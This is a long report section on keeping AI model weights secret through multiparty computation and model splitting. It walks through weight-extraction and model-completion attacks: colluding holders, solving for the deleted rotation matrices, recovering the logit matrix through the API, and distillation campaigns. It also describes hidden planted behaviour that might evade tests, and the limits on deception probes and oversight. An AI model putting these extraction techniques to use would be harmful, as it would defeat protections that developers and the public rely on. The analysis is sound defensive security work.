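A successful secret run would keep one set of weights from everyone, but the developer could still make a similar model. If the developer supplied the data and the training program, it could repeat the training in plaintext with about a thousandth of the compute. The holders could jointly choose the random starting weights so that the second model ended up with different weights, but it would probably be about as capable.

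Preventing this would require that no single party have everything needed to train the model. For example, several organisations might each contribute data that they kept in shares. Otherwise the holders would have to rely on a check that the developer wasn't using a large cluster for an unauthorised run. Such a run would at least be slower and more visible than copying a file, and an intruder or government that seized the developer's servers would have to train the model before it had anything to use.

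### Training in plaintext and deleting the original

A more practical plan is to train the model normally, split it in front of witnesses and destroy the original. The holders' inspectors would need to be there from the start of training, since anyone with access could copy the weights before the ceremony. One way to organise it would be:

1. The developer trains the model in a building that the holders' inspectors guard, with no outside connection except a slow one that they monitor.
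2. Every disk stores only encrypted data, and the key exists only in the memory of the machines.
3. At the end, a program that all the holders have examined splits the weights and sends each holder its shares.
4. The holders check that the shared model gives the same answers as the original.
5. The inspectors turn off the machines, which erases the key, and destroy the disks.

The monitored connection matters because 2.1 terabytes can leave through a 100-gigabit-per-second link in under three minutes, but would take more than six months at one megabit per second.

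The creators of Zcash, a cryptocurrency, held a similar ceremony in 2016. Anyone who kept the secret numbers from its set-up could have created counterfeit coins, so six participants generated the numbers jointly, each holding only one piece, and then destroyed their pieces. The result was safe if at least one of them was honest. A ceremony for model weights would be weaker, because the complete model would exist in one place beforehand, and a single dishonest engineer could copy it to a hidden disk even if everyone else were honest.

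This plan fails the first part of the four-part test but would still improve on current practice. The readable weights would exist under guard for a few months, instead of years on servers that many employees can reach. The public would still have to trust that nobody had kept a copy, though inspectors from rival organisations would be more believable than the developer alone.

Updates would weaken the arrangement. Each time the developer wanted to train the model further in plaintext, the holders would have to reconstruct the weights and then repeat the splitting ceremony. Most developers also start on the next model soon after finishing one, so some model would nearly always exist in plaintext, usually the most capable one.

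### Keeping only the last part secret

The developer could instead do most of the training in plaintext and only the last part on shares. If MPC multiplies the work by 1,000, doing the last thousandth on shares would take each holder about as much computing as the entire plaintext run. The developer might be able to afford that, but would still have a readable model that had completed 99.9% of its training.

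Training only a secret adapter would take much less work. Suppose the holders trained one on 100 million tokens for a model the size of Mistral Large 4, and let one another see which experts the model uses. If secret sharing multiplied the computation by 1,000, the training would take each holder about a day on 1,000 H100-class chips. At one gigabyte per token, sending the data would take about three months over a single 100-gigabit-per-second link, or nine days over ten links. The holders would keep the finished adapter in shares even when running the model, whereas VeilTune's parties reconstruct theirs. If the adapter changed only the last third of the layers, the holders could run the earlier layers in plaintext and avoid about two-thirds of the delay, as long as someone was allowed to read the prompt.

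But the original model would be readable, and it would contain most of what a thief wants. Xie and colleagues' results suggest that a secret adapter may add little. As a comparison for their attack, they had the data owner train its own adapter on the public model, using its own few examples. On three simple tasks, this adapter agreed with the secret one on up to 92.2% of test inputs without any attack. On a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the two agreed on at most 72.4%.

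A secret adapter is therefore most useful when its training data is scarce and no single party has all of it. For example, several hospitals could use their combined records to train a medical adapter that none of them could copy. A developer might also leave dangerous material, such as detailed virology, out of the original model's training data and teach it only to a secret-shared adapter for approved researchers. Anyone who stole the original model would not get that knowledge unless they found the same material elsewhere and trained their own adapter.

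## Do cheaper ways of splitting a model protect it well enough?

Several groups have tried to run a shared model at close to its normal speed by letting each party read some of what multiparty computation (MPC) would hide. These methods can stop a thief who breaks into one organisation and has little computing power. They offer much less protection against share holders who work together, or against a company or government that can afford to retrain the missing parts.

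### Giving each party some of the layers

In model splitting, each party holds some of the layers in plaintext, runs them and passes the activations on. AI companies already split large models across machines like this inside their own data centres. Martic and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way to share control. In their example of a training step, Alice has the first layer and Bob has the rest. Alice runs her layer and sends Bob the activations. Bob finishes the forward pass, runs the backward pass through his layers and sends Alice the gradients she needs to update her layer.

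When two parties each hold part of a model, neither can run it alone. If they train it together from random weights, neither ever holds the whole model, a guarantee that no MPC protocol can yet offer for training a large model. But each party can read its own piece, so the protection depends on how hard it is to replace the missing piece.

### How much does it cost to replace a missing layer?

Martic and colleagues measure this as model-completion hardness, the amount of training needed to restore an incomplete model to its original performance, divided by the amount used to train the original. If the original took 100,000 training steps and an attacker needs 40,000 to make up for a missing layer, the hardness is 40%. It can't exceed 100%, because the attacker could always start from scratch. Martic and colleagues assume the attacker has all the training data and every weight except the missing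 ones.

They trained two image classifiers on ImageNet and three game-playing systems, two on Atari games and one on the 3D tasks of DeepMind Lab. They then reset one part of each model to random values and trained it again, either adjusting all the weights or only the missing ones. These are the median results for the cheaper of the two methods:

| Model and task | Missing part | Cost of recovering full performance |
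|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | Any one of seven layers | 39–44% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | One layer or block | 34–36% |
| A3C, Atari | First layer (0.6% of the weights) | 66% |
| A3C, Atari | Largest layer (93% of the weights) | 33% |
| A3C, Atari | Layer that estimates future scores (0.04%) | 11% |
| Rainbow, Atari | One of the first three layers | 70–71% |
| IMPALA, DeepMind Lab | One layer | 39–51% |

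In A3C, the first layer has less than 1% as many weights as the largest layer but took twice as long to replace. Martic and colleagues conclude that the type and position of the missing layers matter more than their size. They also trained versions of AlexNet with 7 million and 55 million weights and found no significant difference in how hard the missing layers were to replace. Giving each party the same number of weights therefore wouldn't ensure that their shares are equally hard to replace.

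The game-playing systems were generally harder to complete because they learn from their own play. With a layer missing, they play badly and have to gather useful experience again. When the attacker also had Rainbow's stored record of earlier games, the training needed to complete it fell from about 70% to between 39% and 52%.

The amount of retraining the image classifiers needed may depend more on the retraining schedule than on which layer was missing. Developers usually lower the learning rate in steps, and accuracy often jumps after each step. In the retraining runs, AlexNet's second step came after 45,000 of 120,000 batches, or 38%, and ResNet50's only step came after 20,000 of 60,000, or 33%. The measured amounts of retraining are close to these percentages whichever layer was missing, so an attacker who lowered the rate sooner might finish sooner. Martic and colleagues call their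 results upper bounds and expect that much faster methods exist.

An attacker who accepts a slightly worse model can skip far more of the training. Recovering 90% of ResNet50's gains from training took the attacker only 2% to 15% of the training originally needed to reach that level. ResNet50 adds each block's input to its output, which spreads what the model has learned more evenly over its layers. Transformers do the same, so language models may be similarly easy to complete.

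Even 40% of a frontier training run would be far too expensive for most thieves. For a run like Grok 4's, that would take about 29 days on 200,000 chips. But a rival company with that many chips could do it, and so could a government that took over those chips.

### What the neighbours can see

The tests from 2018 didn't give the attacker any activations from the original model, though Martic and colleagues mention using them as a possible attack. Parties holding parts of a model would see activations whenever it runs. Suppose five holders each have a fifth of a language model's layers, in order. The second and fourth holders together see all the inputs and outputs of the third holder's layers. They can train replacement layers to produce the same outputs, and each token gives them thousands of numbers to match instead of one correct next word.

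If they also know the prompts and the answers, they can replace the first and last holders' layers in the same way. Two of the five holders could then copy the whole model, probably for much less than the cost in the table.

Dividing every layer among the parties would probably protect the model less than giving each party whole layers. Martic and colleagues expect a model divided this way to be easy to complete, because networks trained with a common method called dropout learn to work with some parts missing.

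Splitting a model also exposes its users' prompts. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) shows that a participant can reconstruct prompts from the activations it receives. One reconstruction was garbled but still clearly described a music video by a British director, filmed in London. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reports recovering the exact input from a model's last-layer activations in 73% of cases. That attack requires the model's weights, so a participant that holds only a few of a secret model's layers couldn't use it directly.

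### Making stolen pieces incompatible

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make pieces of a model useless unless a thief collects them at nearly the same time. The researchers work at Pluralis Research, which wants volunteers to pool their computers to train large models and then earn money from the results. If any volunteer could take the weights, nobody would need to pay the group.

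Plain splitting already works on a fairly large scale. Long and colleagues mention Petals, which runs a model with 70 billion weights on computers spread over the internet at up to 6 tokens per second, and a public training run of a model with 7.5 billion weights. Petals has also run BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights. These systems do not protect against a participant who leaves and rejoins under new names until they have seen every part of the model.

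Their solution changes the weights at regular intervals without changing what the model does. Two neighbouring holders agree on a random matrix. One holder multiplies it into the last matrix of its layers, and the other multiplies the inverse into the first matrix of its layers. Both then delete the random matrix. The random matrix and its inverse cancel out when activations pass from one holder to the next.

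For example, take a random matrix with the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Its inverse has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Each pair of numbers in the table is one row of a matrix:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First holder's last matrix | (1, 2), (3, 1) | (4, 3), (7, 4) |
| Second holder's first matrix | (2, 0), (1, 1) | (1, −1), (0, 2) |
| Product of the two | (4, 2), (7, 1) | (4, 2), (7, 1) |

The product is the same, so the model gives the same answers. But a thief who copied the first holder's matrix before the change and the second holder's after it would get the wrong product, with rows (1, 3) and (3, −1). In a real model, every layer adds its input to its output, so the changes at both ends of a holder's piece mix and the thief can't repair one boundary at a time.

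The system uses random rotations and reflections because other matrices make rounding errors grow exponentially. After 10,000 changes to Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, two small language models, perplexity rose by less than 0.01 with 32-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, the models eventually became unusable unless the holders kept a more precise copy on disk and applied the changes to that copy.

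In tests running Llama-3.2-1B, a change every 30 seconds added about 3% to the delay, 0.1% to the traffic and 10% to the GPU memory. In tests training three sizes of GPT-2 with the Muon optimiser, a change every 100 steps added 1.6% to the running time and left the final results almost the same. The Adam optimiser wouldn't work because it stores averages of squared gradients, and squaring removes the signs needed to convert them after each change. All the tests ran on a single machine, so they don't measure delays between real organisations.

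### Can a thief repair the pieces?

Long and colleagues gave an attacker every layer of Llama-3.2-1B, each from a different period. The assembled model was no better than random weights, with a perplexity of over 60,000. Retraining it to a perplexity of 20, about the same as the original's, took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train a model from scratch to that level. Reaching a stricter target of 17 took about 80%.

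This test on a language model is consistent with Martic and colleagues' results, but its baseline was a small training run. Training from scratch to the stricter target took only 20 billion tokens, while Meta trained the original on up to 9 trillion. Perplexity measures only how well a model predicts text, so the test doesn't show how much of the original's other abilities an attacker could recover, or how much compute that would take. The attacker also had to repair the boundary between every pair of adjacent layers. With five share holders, there would be only four boundaries to repair, which should take less work.

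An attacker can also skip the retraining and work out the random matrix that the holders deleted by comparing activations from before and after the change. In the example, an input of (1, 0) produces activations of (1, 2) before the change and (4, 3) after it. An input of (0, 1) produces (3, 1) and then (7, 4). Only one matrix turns both earlier activations into the later ones, so the attacker can solve for it. For Llama-3.2-1B, the attacker would need the activations for about 2,048 tokens from both before and after the change.

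Long and colleagues consider this impractical because it requires the same inputs in both periods, while the system sends each input at random to one of many copies of the model. They suggest catching participants who feed in false activations by comparing their outputs with those of other copies. But a service run by a few organisations might have only one copy, and an attacker could open an ordinary user account and send the same text twice.

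### What if one holder of each piece colludes?

The scheme assumes that no attacker has every piece at nearly the same time. If one holder of each piece makes a copy at the same moment, the group can assemble the whole model without retraining. The copies can also be made at slightly different times, because each holder sees the latest random matrix before deleting it and can use it to convert its weights between neighbouring periods. A full set of pieces from any three consecutive periods is enough.

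This assumption is reasonable for thousands of strangers. Suppose a model is split into 32 pieces, with ten copies of each, and an attacker controls 1% of the available computers. Long and colleagues' formula, which assumes that the system assigns the pieces at random, gives the attacker about a one-in-five-trillion chance of getting a full set in a year. An attacker with 10% of the computers would have a one-in-four chance of getting one within a minute and a half.

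By contrast, the members of a small group of share holders always have every piece between them, so they could copy the model whenever they all agreed to. The regular changes also don't stop two neighbours from imitating the layers between them, because the neighbours know the random matrices at their own boundaries and can undo their effect.

The changes help against an outsider who breaks into one holder this month and another the next, much as replacing old shares does in secret sharing. But an old piece of a split model is still a readable part of that model, whereas a single old share reveals nothing about the weights.

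Long and colleagues also warn that their scheme would prevent people from inspecting or disabling a model's weights, which could help someone run a harmful service that nobody could take down. They suggest having a varied group of participants monitor the model's behaviour together.

### Shuffling the activations

Another approach keeps the weights and activations in secret shares for the matrix products but computes functions that are harder to compute on shares, such as softmax and GeLU, in plaintext. The parties first shuffle the numbers to hide what they mean. For example, suppose the parties need to replace the negative numbers in the list −2, 5, 1 with zero. One party might receive the list as 5, −2, 1 and return 5, 0, 1. The parties then restore the original order in secret-shared form, giving 0, 5, 1.

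*PermLLM* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used this method to run ChatGLM-6B, a model with over 6 billion weights, at about 3 seconds per token over a link with a 10-millisecond round trip. The answers were identical to the original model's. The user computes the functions on numbers shuffled into an order the provider chooses, and a third party supplies the random material.

Zheng and colleagues also timed PUMA on one large transformer layer over the same link. It took 11.5 seconds, compared with 0.12 seconds for PermLLM. They counted about 1,500 rounds of messages for PUMA, but the extra delay over slower links suggests that many overlapped and that the parties waited for about 150 to 250 round trips. PermLLM's parties waited for about ten. If share holders 10,000 kilometres apart ran a 60-layer model, they would wait about a minute per token with PermLLM and 15 to 25 minutes with PUMA.

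As published, PermLLM gives the provider the weights in plaintext, and the user and the dealer could also recover them by colluding. To run faster on GPUs, it uses ordinary decimals with masks about 100 times as large as the numbers they cover, which don't hide those numbers perfectly.

An attacker may not need to find the right order to steal shuffled weights. Suppose an input of 1 goes to two units with secret weights of 3 and 4, and the attacker sees the outputs 4 and 3 without knowing which unit produced which. The attacker still learns that the weights are 3 and 4, and a model with the two units swapped works just as well if the next layer's weights are swapped to match. This would be much harder in a real model, where every output mixes thousands of weights. Zheng and colleagues argue that shuffling is safe in practice because a list of 4,096 numbers has so many possible orders that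 the count has about 13,000 digits, but that count doesn't measure how hard this attack would be.

Published attacks on shuffling have mostly tried to recover users' text. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) describes one method, in which the attacker guesses the next token, computes the activations it would produce, and compares them with the shuffled activations in a way that ignores order. The paper's own attack works on activations that have been mixed together as well as shuffled, as long as the system reuses the same secret transformation. *CENTAUR* (2024) tested attacks on the intermediate results that earlier shuffling schemes leave unshuffled, and one attack recovered over 90% of the private text.

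Many of these attacks require a public model to test guesses against, which a share holder wouldn't have if the weights were secret. They still show that counting possible orders is a poor way to judge security, and MPC's security proofs don't rely on such a count.

### How the options compare with MPC

The table leaves out confidential computing, another cheaper option, which relies on the makers of the hardware.

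| Method | What one holder learns about the weights | What a colluding group learns | Running time | Largest language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-party MPC (PUMA) | Nothing beyond what the answers reveal | Any two: everything | 200 s for one token | 7 billion weights |
| Two-party MPC with a dealer (Sigma) | The provider: everything. The other party: nothing | The dealer and the other party: everything | 38 s for one token, plus 6.6 minutes of preparation | 13 billion |
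| Model splitting (Petals) | Its own layers | All holders: everything. Fewer: enough to retrain the rest | Up to 6 tokens per second with 70 billion weights | At least 176 billion |
| Unextractable Protocol Models | Its own layers | One holder of each piece at nearly the same time: everything | 3% added delay, in simulation | 1 billion |
| PermLLM | The provider: everything. The user: shuffled activations | The dealer and the user: everything | 3 s per token | 6 billion |

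Splitting a model gives a single holder more to work with than PUMA does, even though recovering the exact model takes all the holders of a split model and only two of PUMA's three. A single PUMA holder has nothing it can use, while a single holder of a split model has a working part of the model and sees activations that help it train the rest. A government that seized one of five holders of a split model would get a fifth of the weights and could use its own chips to train a replacement for the other four-fifths.

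### Combining splitting with secret sharing

A developer can also secret-share only some of the layers. *SECO* (Chen and Khisti, 2024) puts the first few layers on a gateway server and divides the weights of the rest among remote servers as secret shares. Its goal was to reduce the work for users' devices, and it cut the time a user has to stay connected by a factor of up to 9.9 compared with an earlier system. A similar design for protecting weights would avoid MPC's overhead on the readable layers, but an attacker who had those layers would only need to replace the others. Martic and colleagues' results suggest choosing the secret layers by how hard they are to retrain, which developers would have to measure for each model.

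Splitting could be more useful for training, where MPC is furthest from practical. Five organisations could each hold a fifth of the layers while training a model from random weights, then turn their layers into secret shares, distribute the shares and delete the originals. No organisation would ever have the whole model. In the earlier example of a run that takes 72 days on 200,000 chips, each organisation would need about 40,000 chips, whereas MPC could require 200 million per holder.

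The traffic would be manageable too. For 30 trillion tokens, with 7,000 two-byte activations per token, neighbours would exchange about 420 petabytes in each direction. Six links of 100 gigabits per second could carry that in 72 days.

The public would have to trust that the organisations hadn't kept copies of their layers or imitated their neighbours' layers during training. This is still better than trusting one developer to delete a complete copy, because a single dishonest organisation would have to retrain most of the model before it could use what it had kept.

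## What is still exposed if the weights stay secret?

Multiparty computation hides everything except the agreed output, but the output is what most people want from a model. Anyone who can send the model questions can have it write code or analyse documents without seeing the weights. A government could leave the shares alone and order the developer to have the model answer its questions.

Stolen weights are still more useful to an attacker than access to the model. A thief can train the model to stop refusing requests, then run it in private for as long as they like. A user of a secret-shared model can only try to get around its refusals with prompts, and the holders can cut that user off. Secret sharing therefore lets the holders stop misuse that they couldn't stop after a theft, if they notice it and are willing to act.

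### Approving millions of queries

A shared model can't run unless enough holders take part, so holders can block uses they object to if enough of them refuse. Bluemke and colleagues suggest making especially sensitive models available to researchers only when several parties approve. At a threshold of two, one refusal blocks a query in a group of five holders, but a group of seven would need three.

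If prompts arrive as secret shares, the holders can't distinguish an order from an intelligence agency from a request for a recipe, so they have no basis for objecting to a particular query. The holders could read the prompts instead, but then several organisations would see every user's private questions.

People couldn't review every query in either case. If a service received ten million queries a day and a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each, every holder would need more than 10,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts.

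The holders would have to approve classes of queries in advance. For example, they might let a hospital send up to 50,000 medical questions a day to one version of the model for a year. Each holder's server would check that a query came with a valid approval, and a filter would check that it was about medicine. If the prompts were secret, the holders could run the filter under MPC and reveal only whether each query passed. If the holders could read the prompts, each could run its own filter, but five filters that each wrongly blocked a different 1% of queries, for example, would together wrongly block 5%.

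Such rules can't stop someone from lying about their purpose. A government could send its queries through an approved customer or, if the developer managed all the accounts, order it to label the queries as ordinary traffic. The holders would need to check customers' identities themselves, which is a lot of work for a service with millions of users.

Harmful use may also be visible only across many queries. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. One such prompt looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is trying to copy the model's abilities. The holders would have to keep records across accounts to detect this, because approving queries one at a time wouldn't reveal the pattern.

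Cloud companies already have a version of this problem. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that Amazon promises not to share its customers' prompts and answers with the developers whose models it offers. This protects customers' privacy, but it may also keep a developer from noticing that a customer is copying its model.

### How an interface revealed exact weights

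*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that users could recover some of a commercial language model's weights just by querying it. The attack targeted the last matrix, which turns the model's final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

The attack works because there are far fewer final activations than tokens. Suppose a model has two final activations and three possible tokens. Its last matrix gives the first token a score equal to the first activation, the second token a score equal to the second activation, and the third token a score equal to their sum. Three prompts might give scores of (2, 5, 7), (1, 1, 2) and (4, 0, 4). The third score is always the sum of the other two, so an attacker can tell that the three scores are computed from only two activations.

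A real model has thousands of final activations and up to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Once an attacker has as many independent lists of scores as the model has activations, every further list is a combination of the earlier ones. The attacker can therefore count the independent lists to learn the number of activations, and can use them to recover the last matrix, except that its columns are mixed in an unknown way.

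Some commercial services showed users the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let them raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. From that, the researchers could reconstruct the full list of scores, which no service showed. For less than $20, they recovered the whole last matrix of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage. They found the number of activations in GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $200 and estimated that recovering its matrix would cost under $2,000. OpenAI had agreed to these tests, and it and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

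The last matrix is a small part of a model. In LLaMA-7B, it has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, which make up about 2% of the weights. It can't generate text without the other layers. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer.

Share holders could prevent this particular attack by releasing only the chosen token. They would also have to stop users from adjusting the scores, because Carlini and colleagues found slower versions of the attack that need only the chosen token and the ability to make such adjustments. A developer that controlled the interface alone could restore that ability in an update, so the holders would have to approve changes to the interface as well as to the model.

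### Copying a model by imitation

Without any of the original weights, a rival can still copy much of what a model can do by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but they can also distill a competitor's model without permission.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract capabilities from its Claude models. In June, it made a similar accusation against operators affiliated with Alibaba, in a letter described in Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American think tank SCSP, compares the figures but warns that nobody has independently verified them.

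| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, using tools and computers, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, using tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

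In September 2026, three US agencies added StepFun and Z.AI to the list of companies accused of distilling American models. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) claims that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and lets them train a frontier model much faster and more cheaply. ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports that China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and accused American companies of distilling Chinese models.

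OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes operators who got its models to reproduce reasoning that OpenAI normally hides from users. They did this without breaking any encryption or getting into a database, and secret-sharing the weights would not have stopped them. The parties holding the shares could keep a model's reasoning in shares and reveal only the final answer, but a user might still persuade the model to repeat its reasoning in that answer.

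MPC might discourage imitation by being expensive. CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Those tokens would cost $1.5 to $4 million at $10 per million, but $300 to $800 million at $2,000 per million, the earlier estimate for a shared model. However, that price would also drive away most honest customers, and an imitator can manage with fewer tokens. CNAS also cites an estimate that DeepSeek trained its R1 model to imitate good solutions using 6.4 billion tokens of examples. That many tokens from a shared model would cost about $13 million, which a large company could easily afford.

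### How much of a model's value can imitation copy?

Small experiments show large gains on narrow tasks. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on answers from commercial models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 0.8% to between 52% and 55%. On MATH, a harder set, it rose from 1% to only 12–16%, and training on the questions and correct answers alone raised it to 11%. The starting scores are so low that some of the improvement probably came from learning to write out the working before answering. The small model generally improved more when trained on full reasoning than on summaries or answers alone, so hiding a model's reasoning makes it harder to copy.

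Some methods improve the weaker model without training it. *D-Skill* (2026) has a strong model and a weaker one attempt the same tasks, then uses the differences to write instructions for the weaker one. This closed 75–95% of the gap between the two models on spreadsheet tasks, a simulated household and chess puzzles. The instructions can improve how a model plans or checks its work, but they can't give it abilities it lacks, such as deeper calculation.

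These results suggest that a rival with a nearly equal model could copy a great deal, while someone with a weak model would mostly improve how that model behaves. Training a nearly equal model still takes a lot of chips and money, whereas a thief with the weights would need only enough chips to run them.

Researchers disagree about how much distillation helps at the frontier. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that training on copied answers mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the big improvements come from later reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. But a rival can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's attempts during that later stage, and Anthropic reports that DeepSeek did this. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* expects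 the exchanges attributed to DeepSeek to have a negligible effect on its next model, but describes Moonshot's and MiniMax's use as much broader.

A White House memorandum from April 2026 claimed that models made by unauthorised distillation don't match the full performance of the originals. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) argues that this is no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of GLM 5.1, a Chinese model.

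The gap between leading models and their followers is a rough measure of what could be lost. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index of general ability. SCSP gives a score of 163 to Claude Fable 5 and 158 to Moonshot's Kimi K3, which the US agencies describe as an imitation of it.

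Neither comparison shows how much of the followers' ability came from imitation, since they also have skilled engineers. CNAS points out that measuring this directly would mean training the same model twice, with and without the copied data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If followers would be only a few months behind anyway, keeping the weights secret protects a fairly short commercial lead. Secrecy would still prevent a government or criminal from getting the exact model immediately, without training anything.

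### What developers could no longer inspect

A developer with plaintext weights can pause a model partway through a sentence and read any of its internal values. Researchers use this to look for activations that rise when the model gives a false answer, or to see what changes when they switch off part of a layer. After an incident, they can rerun the model on the same text and look for the cause. If nobody has the plaintext weights, these values exist only as random-looking shares, and the developer's staff can't read them without the other holders' help.

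They could still test the model by asking it questions, but a test with 10,000 questions and 1,000 tokens per answer would cost about $20,000 instead of $100, using the same estimates as before. These tests may also miss a fault that appears only in rare situations, such as hidden behaviour that a dishonest share holder planted during training.

To address this problem, the holders could agree to run chosen inspections under MPC and reveal only the results. Bluemke and colleagues argue that an outside auditor could use such methods to check a system without learning anything beyond the test results. This would avoid what they call the recursive oversight problem, in which giving an overseer full access creates another party that could misuse that access. They mention a project in which Twitter, Microsoft and three governments planned to let outside researchers audit recommendation systems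 with similar privacy software.

Some inspections would add very little work. A probe, for example, is a list of numbers used to detect something, such as signs of deception. Researchers multiply each number by the matching activation in a layer and add the products. If the activations are 3, −1 and 2 and the probe is 0.5, 1 and 2, the result is 4.5. When the probe is public, each holder can do this on its own shares, exchanging messages only for truncation. The holders can then secretly compare the result with a limit and reveal only whether it is too high.

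The parties would have to limit how many probe results they revealed. In a layer with 7,000 activations, an inspector who saw the exact results of 7,000 different probes on the same token could solve for all the activations. With enough activations from both sides of a weight matrix, the inspector could then solve for the weights.

The holders could also check that nobody had changed the model. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that hides three extra tokens in a user's prompt and compares the model's scores for them with a stored record. Repeated runs of the same model differed by at most 10.9 on the paper's measure, while a single step of fine-tuning changed the scores by at least 471. The method assumes public weights, since a trusted party needs the model to make the record. Holders of a secret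 model could instead make the record jointly when they approved a version. They should do the comparison on shares too, because each check would otherwise reveal three full lists of scores. At that rate, about 2,300 checks could reveal the last matrix of a model with 7,000 final activations.

### Inspections that nobody planned

MPC is much less suitable for research into how a model works. Researchers often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break activations down into features that people can interpret. For a layer with 7,000 activations, an autoencoder with 100,000 features would have 1.4 billion weights. That is more than ten times as many as the largest model anyone appears to have trained from scratch under MPC. Researchers may also want a separate autoencoder for each of many layers.

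Investigations also depend on following up surprising results. With plaintext weights, a researcher might try 200 ideas in a week, most of them wrong. Under MPC, someone would have to turn each idea into a program that worked on shares, and every holder would have to check that the program's output didn't leak the weights. If approval took one day per idea, the same investigation would take more than six months. The holders could approve a set of standard tools in advance, but an unfamiliar fault might need a new one.

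The computation would be less of an obstacle. To investigate an incident with 10,000 tokens of text, the holders could process the record in one pass instead of generating it again. At one gigabyte of communication per token, this would take about 13 minutes over a 100-gigabit-per-second link, plus the time for the arithmetic. But the holders would need to have kept the text, which might conflict with a promise to keep users' prompts secret.

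Developers could do some of the research outside the multiparty computation. If they trained the model in plaintext, they could study it before splitting the weights, but the longer they took, the more time people would have to copy it. They could also keep a smaller model, trained in the same way, in readable form, and researchers could develop probes and tools on it before adapting them to the shared model. However, some faults might appear only in the larger model, and a probe that worked on one model would probably need to be refitted for the other.

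After a serious incident, the holders could agree to rebuild the weights in a guarded building and give investigators full access. However, anyone in the building might copy the weights, which is also a risk during the splitting ceremony. This option would also give a government that wanted the weights a reason to claim that a serious incident had happened.
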